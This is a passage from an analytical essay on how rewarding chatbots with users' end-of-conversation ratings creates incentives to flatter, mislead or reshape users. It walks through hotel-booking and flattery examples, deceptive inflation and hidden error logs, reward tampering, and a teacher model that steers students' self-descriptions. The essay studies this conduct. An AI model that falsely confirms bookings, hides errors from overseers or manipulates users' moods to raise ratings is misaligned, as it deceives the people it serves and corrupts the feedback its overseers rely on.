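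The researchers had 90 paid workers talk to the chatbots and rate them on seven-point scales. Among chatbots trained on a single reward, the one trained on user sentiment scored highest for quality, at 2.47, against 2.14 for the one trained on users' votes. The margins of error overlap and both scores are low, but the result is some evidence that sentiment is a useful signal.

Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users but no better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues suggest that their rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation. I would add that users rated their own conversations, so a better mood could have raised those ratings too. Since the ratings did not improve, either the cheerful language did little to improve users' moods or their moods had little effect on how they rated. Positive words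 in a reply are weak evidence about a user's mood or rating.

A follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, used 45,179 pairs. It explicitly treats interaction with a human as the environment and computes the reward from the human's response. In a test with 80 new users, its method led to more positive responses and better ratings than an existing learning method. This result supports the method but doesn't establish that positive responses are safe to reward.

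### A reward model fitted to users' ratings

Once its training is over, a reward model is a transcript-based reward, because any stranger who runs it on the same transcript will get the same score. But if developers fitted it to users' own ratings, those ratings already contain the effects of mood. With enough data, the model learns the average rating that follows each transcript:

$$\hat{R}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \tau] = q(\tau) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[m \mid \tau].$$

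In the flattery example, this is again 1.2 for flattery and 1.0 for work, with the average effect of mood now a feature of the text.

The policy now has an incentive to write words that usually raise ratings, whether or not they affect the person reading them. A user immune to flattery would have given the flattering conversation 0.4, but the reward model gives it 1.2 unless her replies show that the flattery failed. For such users, the reward model's score is a worse reward than their own ratings would be.

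Users' existing moods can also distort the reward model. If cheerful users write warmer messages and give higher ratings, the reward model will associate warm messages with high scores, even when the assistant didn't cause their good mood. The policy can then increase its reward by getting users to write warm messages.

Ratings from strangers would remove the user's mood from the data, though flattery might still affect the strangers. If developers keep retraining the reward model on new ratings from users, a policy that changes users can also change the rewards in later training.

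### A reward function frozen at the start

What if the user's standards were fixed before the system had a chance to influence her? The **initial reward** objective does this by using her starting state, $\theta_0$, throughout:

$$U_{\mathrm{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

This would remove the advantage of the false three-week warning in the hotel example. If the traveller initially hoped for a refund within two days, a ten-day wait would fall short of that hope by the same amount, whatever the assistant told her later. However, an assistant would also get no credit for honestly correcting an unrealistic hope.

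Carroll and colleagues describe a less benign case, in which developers fit a reward model to the current preferences of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. The same problem arises if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it will influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this **reward lock-in**. Retraining may not help, because Bob, once influenced, will again say that he wants to stay as he is.

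Initial reward can also favour moving a person away from his initial state. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

Initial Derek values being a poet, so the best policy under his initial reward function is to turn him into one and keep him one. Poet Derek scores each further step at −10, or −100 over ten steps, but his scores don't count. The assistant gains nothing from changing how Derek judges his life, but it does so anyway because becoming a poet, the outcome initial Derek values most, also changes his judgement. Carroll and colleagues note that the later person can be arbitrarily unhappy in such examples.

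One could reply that Derek knew about the unhappiness and wanted to be a poet anyway, so the assistant is respecting his considered choice. I think this is a serious reply in Derek's case, but it doesn't apply to someone who did not foresee how she would change. In either case, freezing the reward function does not ensure that the system won't change the person.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* has a more favourable result for a related design, in which an agent plans using its current reward function. The paper proves that one version of this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its later reward functions. The proof assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. A file on a computer might satisfy this assumption, but a user's mood doesn't, because it affects what she types next.

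### When the rater has a false picture

False beliefs need separate treatment because a stranger may share them. Suppose a hotel booking tool returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that her room is booked. The transcript doesn't include the error, so a stranger who reads it will be as pleased as she is. The test detects the problem only if the stranger can also see the tool's output, or if the user has reached the hotel and found that she has no booking before she scores the transcript again.

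The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' booking environment are in this position, and they tend to give negative feedback when the assistant mentions an error. Williams and colleagues point out that this limitation affects all users equally, whereas only some users are easy to manipulate emotionally.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when a rater sees only part of what a system did. Let $G(\vec{s})$ be the true return of a sequence of events $\vec{s}$. The rater sees only the observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and judges by the return she expects under that belief:

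$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}\,')\right].$$

They consider raters who compare pairs of sequences, and show that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback then favours policies with the highest average $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$. An end-of-conversation rating would create the same incentive if the user honestly reported her estimate of how well things went.

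Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the hotel assistant's bookings fail. A real booking is worth 1 to the user, and an admitted failure is worth 0 because she can book elsewhere. A false confirmation is worth −2 because she turns up to find no room. When the assistant tells her that the room is booked, she gives this a 0.9 probability of being true, so she values the message at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$.

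| Policy | True return | Return as the user judges it | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit failures | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Always claim success | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

Lying lowers the true return by 1.0 but doubles the return the user perceives, because it makes her overestimate what she received. Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**, which occurs when a policy looks better to the rater than a reference policy does and makes her overestimate its performance more.

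A policy can also sacrifice performance to avoid being underestimated, which they call **overjustification**. Their example is a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour each week. She could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of it, but the meeting is less useful.

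Their central theorem compares a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal to the rater with a policy that looks optimal to her but isn't. If the events fully determine what the rater sees, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

The reasoning is short. For any policy,

$$\text{perceived return} = \text{true return} + \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}.$$

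The policy that looks optimal has a higher perceived return but a lower true return than the policy that is actually optimal. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimate, which makes it a case of overjustification.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log a human reads. An empty log may mean the assistant never tried the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the human thinks a hidden error is unlikely enough, training favours hiding errors. In simulations with a synthetic human, the policy switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

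Greater suspicion would help in the hotel example too. The lie stops increasing the assistant's reward when the user's trust in a confirmation falls below two-thirds. If she knew that the assistant always claimed success, she would give the claim a 0.5 probability of being true and value the message at −0.5, its true average value. Lang and colleagues show that this holds generally for a perfect reasoner who knows the exact policy, but they call that case unrealistic. A customer who books one room has little chance to learn how often the assistant lies.

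Developers could also try to correct for what the rater couldn't see. But even if they knew exactly how she forms her beliefs, they might not be able to infer what she values from her feedback. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can't tell from her choices how much she minds the suppression. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulated settings where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. Training with the correction found it in three, but the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

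The model has two limits that matter for conversation. It assumes the rater has no changing internal state, so it covers false beliefs but not shifts in mood or preference. It also leaves out systems that report the results of their own actions to people, as a booking assistant does. The hotel example gets around this by counting the assistant's message as one of the events, and the arithmetic still works. But a system that writes its own reports has many more ways to mislead than one that can only hide a line in a log.

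### Gaming or tampering?

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats exploiting the process that produces the reward as gaming and inappropriately influencing that process as tampering.

Williams and colleagues call their own cases "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as to her preferences or values. They found it more natural to describe their trained models as exploiting flaws in how users give feedback than as modifying the users, though they concede that the mathematics allows either description.

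The two criteria give different answers for a change that is real but brief:

| Behaviour | Did it change the process that produces the rating? | Did it change the person lastingly? |
|---|---|---|
| A confident tone that raters already reward | No: gaming | No: gaming |
| Sympathy that makes a user generous for ten minutes | Yes: tampering | No: gaming |
| A year of conversations that changes what a user wants | Yes: tampering | Yes: tampering |

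A false booking confirmation is harder to classify because it changes the user's information rather than her standards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats interference with the information that a reward function receives as one of two types of reward tampering, but also calls it a variety of gaming, which its introduction excludes from reward tampering.

For end-of-conversation ratings, I think the better criterion is whether the system had changed the rater by the time she gave her score. A good mood can affect the rating even if it lasts only ten minutes, and the policy gets the same reward whether or not the mood lasts until the evening. How long the change lasts matters more for judging the harm to the user.

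## How does a rating of a whole conversation differ from a rating of one response?

A rating of one response can reward only that response, whereas a rating of the whole conversation rewards every message the assistant sent. **Credit assignment** is the problem of working out how much each message contributed to the rating. The simplest training methods avoid it by giving every message the same credit.

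### How one score reaches every message

A language model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, $w$. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the average final rating. For a conversation of $H$ turns with final rating $G$, that direction is the average, over many conversations, of

$$(G-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model sends message $a_t$ after the conversation so far, $s_t$. Each term in the sum is a change in the weights that would make that message more probable. The **baseline** $b$ is a reference score, such as the average rating of similar conversations. Because $G-b$ multiplies the whole sum, every message's term is scaled by the same factor, which pushes the message's probability up if the conversation scored above the baseline and down if it scored below.

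The user's replies don't appear in this expression. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of the model's probabilities and the user's:

$$P_w(\tau)=P(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(x_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The user's probabilities don't depend on $w$, so they drop out when we differentiate the logarithm. Her reactions and mood still matter because they affect $G$.

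Suppose two conversations about the failed hotel booking end in the same last message, which confirms a refund within ten days. The first opened with the warning about three weeks, and the second opened with the true figure. The users rate the first conversation 5 and the second 3, and the baseline is 4. The warning gets a credit of $5-4=+1$, and the honest opening gets $3-4=-1$. The shared last message gets +1 in the first conversation and −1 in the second, and these credits roughly cancel if the model treats the two contexts alike. After the update, the model is more likely to open with the warning.

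This can happen without the model planning it, because the update makes the warning more common even if the model produced it by chance.

A single pair of conversations is poor evidence about an opening, since ratings vary for many other reasons. But suppose the warning raises the average rating by 0.5, and ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 32 conversations for each opening, the difference would be two standard errors from zero. Training uses far more conversations than that. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated eight for each of 128 tasks at every training step. Training can therefore still identify an opening that raises ratings across many conversations, even with equal credit within each one.

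Zhao and colleagues use a common variant that also divides $G-b$ by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. The standard deviation in the hotel example is 1, so the credits don't change. If every conversation in a group gets the same score, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happened in 39% of groups for the smaller of their two models, because the attempts at a task had all succeeded or all failed.

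More refined methods divide the credit between turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model, called a value model, to predict the final result from the conversation so far. In the simplest version, a message gets credit for the change in that prediction. If the predicted rating is 4.0 at the start and 4.6 after the warning and the user's reply, the warning gets 0.6. If she then gives a five, the remaining messages share 0.4. The incentive to shape the user remains, and more accurate credit assignment lets training find the messages that shape her with fewer conversations.

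### What earlier turns add

Suppose the user's rating is again quality plus $\lambda$ times mood, but she now compares two replies, A and B, to the same conversation. She brings the same mood to both, so the difference between her ratings is

$$r_A-r_B=(q_A-q_B)+\lambda(m_A-m_B),$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the changes in mood that the replies themselves cause. The effect of earlier turns on her mood has cancelled out. An end-of-conversation rating has no such cancellation, because the two openings left two users in different moods. The protection is incomplete even for single replies, since a change in the rater's beliefs could change which reply she prefers. But her choice would still give credit to the reply and none to the message that changed her beliefs.

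Earlier turns also reveal what kind of user will give the rating. In the flattery example with two groups of users, being able to tell the groups apart raised the best average return from 1.0 to 1.2. A question that revealed the user's group would therefore be worth asking if it lowered the final rating by less than 0.2. The question might be as ordinary as "How are you feeling about all this?" A stranger who scored it alone would see a polite message that solves nothing, but a rating at the end of the conversation also credits it for the better-targeted flattery that follows.

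A rating of the whole conversation also rewards good questions. Asking the traveller whether she needs the money before Friday doesn't speed up her refund, but her answer may lead the assistant to suggest a faster method of payment. A reward that ignored such later effects would discourage these questions.

In a conversation, the assistant helps determine what the user asks for next. For example, an assistant that can't speed up a refund could offer to write a complaint to the bank. A user who accepts has replaced a hard request with an easy one, and may be pleased with the letter. When developers train on single responses to a fixed set of prompts, no response can earn reward by changing the next prompt.

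### Crowdworkers who hold the conversation

Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers talked with the assistant and chose between two replies at every turn, so their role was between that of an anonymous paid rater and that of an ordinary user.

| | Stranger scores one response | Crowdworker chooses at every turn | User rates at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could earlier turns have changed the rater? | No | Yes | Yes |
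| Has the model read the rater's own messages? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the model affect her next request? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does her last judgement give credit to the opening? | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for training. When a crowdworker makes her fourth choice in a conversation, she compares two replies that follow the same earlier messages, so her choice can't reward those messages. The model may learn to fit a reply to what she has already revealed, but an early message that only prepares her for a later one gets no credit from her later choice.

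Crowdworkers also had more control over the conversation than customers do, because their choices shaped what followed. Bai and colleagues observe that conversations in the helpfulness task tended to improve as they went on. In a separate task, they asked workers to provoke harmful replies and choose the worse one, and those conversations tended to deteriorate.

The models' influence on workers could also build up across conversations. When Bai and colleagues vetted their most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers later retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time sending them back to the workers. In one test, the gaps between models' scores were smaller than in earlier work. The researchers mainly attribute this to a change in how they generated replies, but they also suggest that workers' expectations may have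 changed as they got used to better models. If so, training had changed how workers rated replies without any single message being manipulative.

There is a little evidence against large effects on workers within a conversation. The reward model predicted their choices slightly better on the first turn than on later ones, but its accuracy was nearly constant after that. If each turn had changed the workers further in ways the text didn't show, we would expect its accuracy to keep falling. The test can't detect changes that did show in the text, because the reward model could take those into account.

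### What stays the same

A single response can also flatter or mislead, even without earlier turns to prepare for it. One long reply could contradict itself by warning of a three-week wait in its first paragraph and promising ten days in its last. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two human-written answers to a question about American presidential elections. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the other was detailed and confident but contained errors. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update is probably an example of this problem in a deployed product.

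Credit assignment is also a problem within a single response. A language model writes a response in small pieces of text called tokens, and one score for the response can reinforce all of them. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues point out that their mathematics covers this case if each token counts as an action. The environment then only adds each token to the text. In a conversation, a person responds to each message before the model writes the next one, so the model can learn from her reactions and adjust.

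### Where current methods place the reward

The following methods all train with simulated users, but they differ in who or what supplies the score and how much of the conversation that score covers.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues train on preferences between whole conversations. They look for a policy $\pi^*$ that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

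where $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation held by $\pi$ to one held by $\pi'$. They argue that judging each turn separately can be misleading. When a chatbot asks for more details instead of answering, for example, a rater can't tell whether this was wise until she sees the user's reply and what the chatbot does with it.

Their other example is a seller who asks too high a price, which can be part of a strategy to raise the final price even though it may look like a mistake at first. The warning about three weeks is similar, because an unwelcome opening figure makes a later one look better. The central difficulty with whole-conversation feedback is that a method that can reward a useful clarifying question can also reward the warning, since both get credit for what the user does later.

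In the main experiment, one model played a teacher and another a student, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. Gemini Ultra preferred the teacher trained on whole-conversation feedback to the one trained on single-turn feedback in 82% of comparisons for the larger of two model sizes, and in 55% for the smaller. The benefit seems real, but the judge's instructions described good teaching by features "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as enthusiasm and encouragement, so the result is about how well the conversations read to a third party. A real customer usually has only one conversation about her refund, so she couldn't make this comparison herself.

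*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) combines a score for each turn with one score for the whole five-turn conversation. A language model plays a user, such as a child or an expert, and rates each reply. A separate language model then scores the user's satisfaction with the whole conversation as 0 or 1. This second score determines how much weight the assistant gives to helpfulness and to harmlessness for that kind of user.

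Optimising the single-turn ratings produced replies that were acceptable individually but harmful over the five turns, whereas the combined method had higher satisfaction scores. A score for the whole conversation can therefore reveal harm that single-turn ratings do not show. The design also limits how the assistant can exploit that score, because the score is used to choose between ways of weighting two goals and does not directly reward a particular opening. A weighting that happened to produce more flattery could still be chosen.

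Qian and colleagues compare ways of scoring a whole conversation with ways of dividing credit between its turns. Simulated users supply the replies, while the environments mostly use fixed rules to award points for progress. If turn $j$ earns $r_j$ points, the score for the conversation is either their sum or

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The second version gives more weight to early progress. With equal credit for every turn, it raised the average test score of the larger trained model from 0.508 to 0.565. Changing how credit was divided between turns, while keeping the second version, made a difference of at most 0.031. Using only the points each turn earned caused training to collapse, because many useful turns earn none. In a guessing game, for example, a good question narrows the possibilities but scores nothing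 by itself.

One environment is a persuasion task that defines success as a change in the simulated user's attitude. Real people took part only in the final evaluation. On the guessing game, both trained models scored 0.78 with real people, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 with a simulator, partly because people volunteered hints. The simulator made this game harder than real people did, which shows that a simulator's responses can differ from people's.

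Zhao and colleagues add credit based on the user's next message. A program checks the final database to see whether the task succeeded, which provides the main reward. The simulated user also produces a hidden label with each message. The label counts as +1 if the user confirms something, provides requested information or closes the conversation. It counts as −1 if she asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes her goal, and as 0 if she is vague. Training compares these labels across conversations at the same turn and gives each stretch of assistant activity the credit

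$$A_t=A^{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,A_t^{\text{reaction}}.$$

This raised the average success rate across nine test domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. In a separate single run, the smaller model did slightly worse when trained with random reaction labels than when trained on outcomes alone, so the content of the reactions mattered.

Reaction credit applies only to what the assistant did just before the reaction, so it doesn't reward an opening message for an effect three turns later. It does give the assistant an incentive to avoid objections, which it could do by discouraging them or by making better proposals. Favourable reactions rose from 70% to 83% during one training run, and either behaviour could explain the rise. The database check provides some protection, since a customer's agreement can't turn a failed booking into a successful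 one. Zhao and colleagues also limit the weight of the reactions to reduce the risk that the model exploits the simulator.

The clearest example of steering comes from a method that rewards learning about the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, use the same teaching task, with simulated students who prefer either stories or hands-on activities. A reward model trained on a language model's preferences scores the finished conversation. After each turn, another model guesses the student's type, and the teacher receives a bonus of

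$$p_{t+1}(u^*)-p_t(u^*),$$

where $p_t(u^*)$ is the probability that the guess assigns to the student's true type $u^*$ before the turn. A language-model judge found this teacher better adapted to the student than an ordinary one in 75% of comparisons, although it preferred the ordinary teacher's conversations for overall quality in 60%.

Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that bonuses of this general form leave the best policy unchanged, but the theorem covers discounted rewards over an unlimited number of turns. In a conversation that ends, the undiscounted bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so they favour policies that make the student's type easier to identify.

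Another version rewarded the guessing model for being certain, whether or not it was right. In a sample conversation, a student says that he loves stories and games. The teacher replies that it "actually" prefers "hands-on learning too" and proposes experiments. The student agrees and now says he learns best by doing things. The teacher made the student easier to classify by changing what he said about himself. The researchers call this "controlling behavior". The judge found this teacher better adapted than the ordinary one in 96% of comparisons for students who preferred hands-on activities, but in only 0.5% for those who preferred stories.

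The accuracy bonus avoided this problem because the researchers knew each student's type, having assigned it themselves. Developers often won't know this about real customers, but they can always measure certainty. The judge of overall quality didn't penalise the steering either. It preferred the steering teacher to the ordinary one in about 65% of comparisons, even among students who preferred stories.

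## Under what conditions does shaping the user pay?

Shaping the user pays when the best policy that changes her state earns a higher return than the best policy that leaves it alone. With an end-of-conversation rating, this requires five conditions:

1. The rating depends on the rater's state.
2. The system can change that state.
3. The change lasts until she gives the rating.
4. The gain exceeds what the same turns would have earned by helping.
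5. The cost to the user doesn't reach the reward in time.

For the flattery example, one inequality covers all five. Suppose flattery raises the user's mood by $\Delta m$, a fraction $f$ of that rise remains when she rates, and mood has weight $\lambda$ in her score. Flattery also lowers the quality of the help by $\Delta q$, and she subtracts $c$ for any harm she has noticed by then. Flattery pays if

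$$\lambda f\,\Delta m > \Delta q + c.$$

The original example has $\Delta m = 1$, $f = 1$, $\Delta q = 0.6$ and $c = 0$, so the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.6. The left side is a product, so it is zero if mood doesn't affect the score, if flattery doesn't affect mood, or if the effect has worn off.

A model may never learn a behaviour that would increase its reward. To learn it, the model has to produce it at least occasionally during training, and the effect on ratings has to be large enough to distinguish from noise.

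### What fails without each condition

A reward for completing a task needn't depend on the user's mood. In *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents that use tools while talking to users, the agent gets 1 if it completes the task in accordance with its instructions and 0 otherwise, however the conversation went. Calming an upset traveller may still benefit the agent if it helps her find her reference number, but only because the agent can use the number to complete the task.

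Removing the user's state from the reward does not stop a policy from exploiting the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a policy writes up to four replies to a simulated patient and a reward model scores each one. Some of the exploits the policy learned were the same as in training on single responses, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a list of options. These can raise the score without changing the patient's mood.

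Some raters are also hard to change. Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward function uninfluenceable if she passes through the same states with the same probabilities under every policy. A traveller who gives three stars to any ten-day refund, whatever the assistant tells her, nearly fits this definition. An assistant could still exploit her existing tastes, but it would gain nothing by trying to change her.

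Suppose an effect on mood halves with each further turn. If the assistant flatters the user on the first of five turns, only one-sixteenth of the effect remains after the fifth, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 9.6 for flattery to be worthwhile. Flattery in the last message would keep its full effect, so the incentive to flatter remains, but the best time to do it moves to the end of the conversation. Beliefs are different because a traveller who expects a three-week wait may keep expecting it until someone corrects her.

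The last condition is whether the user discovers the harm before rating. Suppose she gives 5 to a false booking confirmation that she believes, 2 to an admitted failure and 1 to a lie she has discovered. If she discovers the lie before rating with probability $p$, lying earns an average rating of $5 - 4p$, which is higher than the rating for honesty whenever $p$ is below 0.75. This threshold depends on how she rates admitted failures. If she gave them a 4 instead, lying would earn a higher average rating only when $p$ was below 0.25.

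There is some evidence from real users that ratings can fail to reflect harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for those that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

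The researchers also found users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". One would expect this if users approve of a conversation before they experience its harm. But the regrets and the ratings come from different analyses, so they don't show that the same people approved first and regretted it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the higher ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer to the assistant, in which case some of these users might never regret the conversation.

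### One rating or several

Carroll and colleagues describe the reward that a system gives up while it influences someone as an **opportunity cost**. In the flattery example, this is the 0.6 of quality that the first turn could have added. Flattering the user once can more easily make up for that loss if it raises several ratings.

Suppose the user rates each of $N$ messages separately and her better mood lasts throughout. Flattery in the first message lowers the quality of that message by 0.6 but adds $\lambda$ to every rating. The total gain is $N\lambda - 0.6$, so flattery pays once

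$$\lambda > \frac{0.6}{N}.$$

With three ratings, the threshold is 0.2. At $\lambda = 0.3$, flattery loses 0.3 overall if the user rates once and gains 0.3 if the user rates three times.

With a single final rating, there is no such multiplication, so the threshold stays at 0.6 even if the conversation continues for ten turns. The multiplication also disappears if each rating covers the whole conversation so far, because the lost quality then lowers every rating too. Averaging the $N$ ratings instead of adding them doesn't change the threshold, provided the assistant can't change $N$.

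Fading limits the effect. If half the improvement in mood disappears between ratings, three ratings lower the threshold only to about 0.34, and no number of ratings can lower it below 0.3.

Some training methods explicitly pass later rewards back to earlier messages. One version that Qian and colleagues tested, **reward-to-go**, credits each turn with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns. They describe this as rewarding early moves that make later success possible. If the rewards were a user's ratings, the same method would credit early flattery for its effect on later ratings.

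Williams and colleagues built an environment in which an early message can affect later feedback. A simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If she tries it, she enjoys it, which can raise her ratings for the rest of the conversation. An assistant that plays down the risks can therefore receive higher ratings later. The researchers call the set-up unrealistic, but argue that a model might identify the users most likely to enjoy the harmful action at first and encourage only them.

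More frequent ratings don't always favour shaping, because they can also record the discomfort it causes. Suppose the traveller would rate the first four messages 2 each and the last one 5 if she heard the false three-week warning, but would rate every message 3 if she got honest answers. Honesty scores higher if the ratings are added together (15 to 13), but the warning scores higher if only the last rating counts (5 to 3). A single final rating therefore rewards an assistant for worrying a user first and relieving her later, whereas repeated ratings reward it for cheering her up early.

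### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier papers gave conflicting advice about the horizon. Some recommended keeping it short to avoid influencing the user, others described influence that earns reward within a single step, and one suggested a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten turns, a system can't do it in training conversations that end after five. Nor can it teach a difficult idea that needs ten turns.

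A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. Under real-time reward, for example, Bob's first conspiracy theory earns 110 less than doing nothing, and it takes two later ones, each earning 90 more than doing nothing, to make up the loss.

Finally, a longer horizon can reveal drawbacks that appear later. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than ordinary news, but the reader becomes disillusioned and engages less with later recommendations.

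As an example with invented numbers, suppose a trusting reader gives ordinary news a reward of 2 and clickbait a reward of 3, but seeing clickbait disillusions the reader, who then gives everything 0. Over one step, clickbait earns 3 and news earns 2. Over two steps, opening with clickbait earns 3 in total, while two news stories earn 4. Opening with clickbait is therefore better only when the horizon is a single step.

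But the best plan over two steps is news followed by clickbait, which earns 5. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the best policy for a fixed number of steps likewise shows news until the last step, then clickbait. In a continuing interaction, a system that always plans at least one step ahead keeps showing news because it never reaches a last step. The last message before an end-of-conversation rating is like the last story. If it misleads the user, she may trust the assistant less the following week, but the reward doesn't include that loss because it ends with the conversation.

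Carroll and colleagues give an abstract example in which all three effects appear. Doing nothing earns a reward of 1 at every step. Influence requires two preparatory steps, which earn −10 each, and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Does influence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | No, and the person's state cannot change yet |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | No, although her state can now change |
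| 5 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Yes |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | No |

Influencing the user increases reward only at horizons from 6 to 15. In a contrived case the paper constructs, it does so at every odd horizon but no even one, so neither shorter nor longer horizons are safer in general.

Lengthening a recommender's horizon can also discourage one kind of influence while encouraging another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to make users addicted, which takes more steps than misleading them once. Their example is hypothetical, and they say it is an open question whether real recommenders learn such long-term strategies.

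*MONA* (2025) notes that an agent trained with a horizon of one can still gain by misleading the person who approves its current action.

The effective horizon can also be longer than it appears. A video service might choose one recommendation at a time but rank each by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining on such a measure leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, if the predictions are accurate enough. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains a model to choose each message to raise the predicted final rating is in effect optimizing over the whole conversation.

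Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is evidence about what their method could learn and leaves open whether influencing the user would have increased reward.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that influence eventually pays in a simple class of DR-MDPs, the decision processes in which a system can change the person's reward function. A **two-reward DR-MDP** has two possible states of the person, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$), and meets these assumptions:

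- Every action has a fixed result, with no randomness.
- The person starts in $\theta_N$ and changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a situation that it can reach.
- Once she is in $\theta_I$, she never returns to $\theta_N$.

The theorem also assumes that the numbers of situations and actions are finite. It compares long-run averages of real-time reward, which scores each step from the person's state at that step:

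$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\pi,s,\theta,h).$$

Here $U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\pi,s,\theta,h)$ is the total over $h$ steps when policy $\pi$ starts in situation $s$ with the person in state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting situation, $s_I$ the situation just after the influence action, and $\Pi_N$ the set of policies that never influence her. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$,

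$$\bar r(\pi,s_I,\theta_I)-\max_{\pi_N\in\Pi_N}\bar r(\pi_N,s_0,\theta_N)>\epsilon.$$

If an influenced person gives a higher average score in the long run than the system could ever get without influence, then every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person once the horizon $H$ is long enough.

The proof depends on comparing a fixed loss with a growing gain. Reaching the influence action takes a fixed number of steps, so the policy can lose only a fixed amount of reward on the way. Afterwards it gains more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, which over enough steps exceeds any fixed loss. If preparation loses $C$ in total and each later step gains $g$, the total gain exceeds the loss after more than $C/g$ later steps.

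Clickbait doesn't meet the theorem's premise, because a disillusioned reader gives lower scores in the long run, so it isn't a counterexample. Bob also falls outside the theorem, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but influencing him is still worthwhile from the third step. The theorem's assumptions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for influence to be worthwhile.

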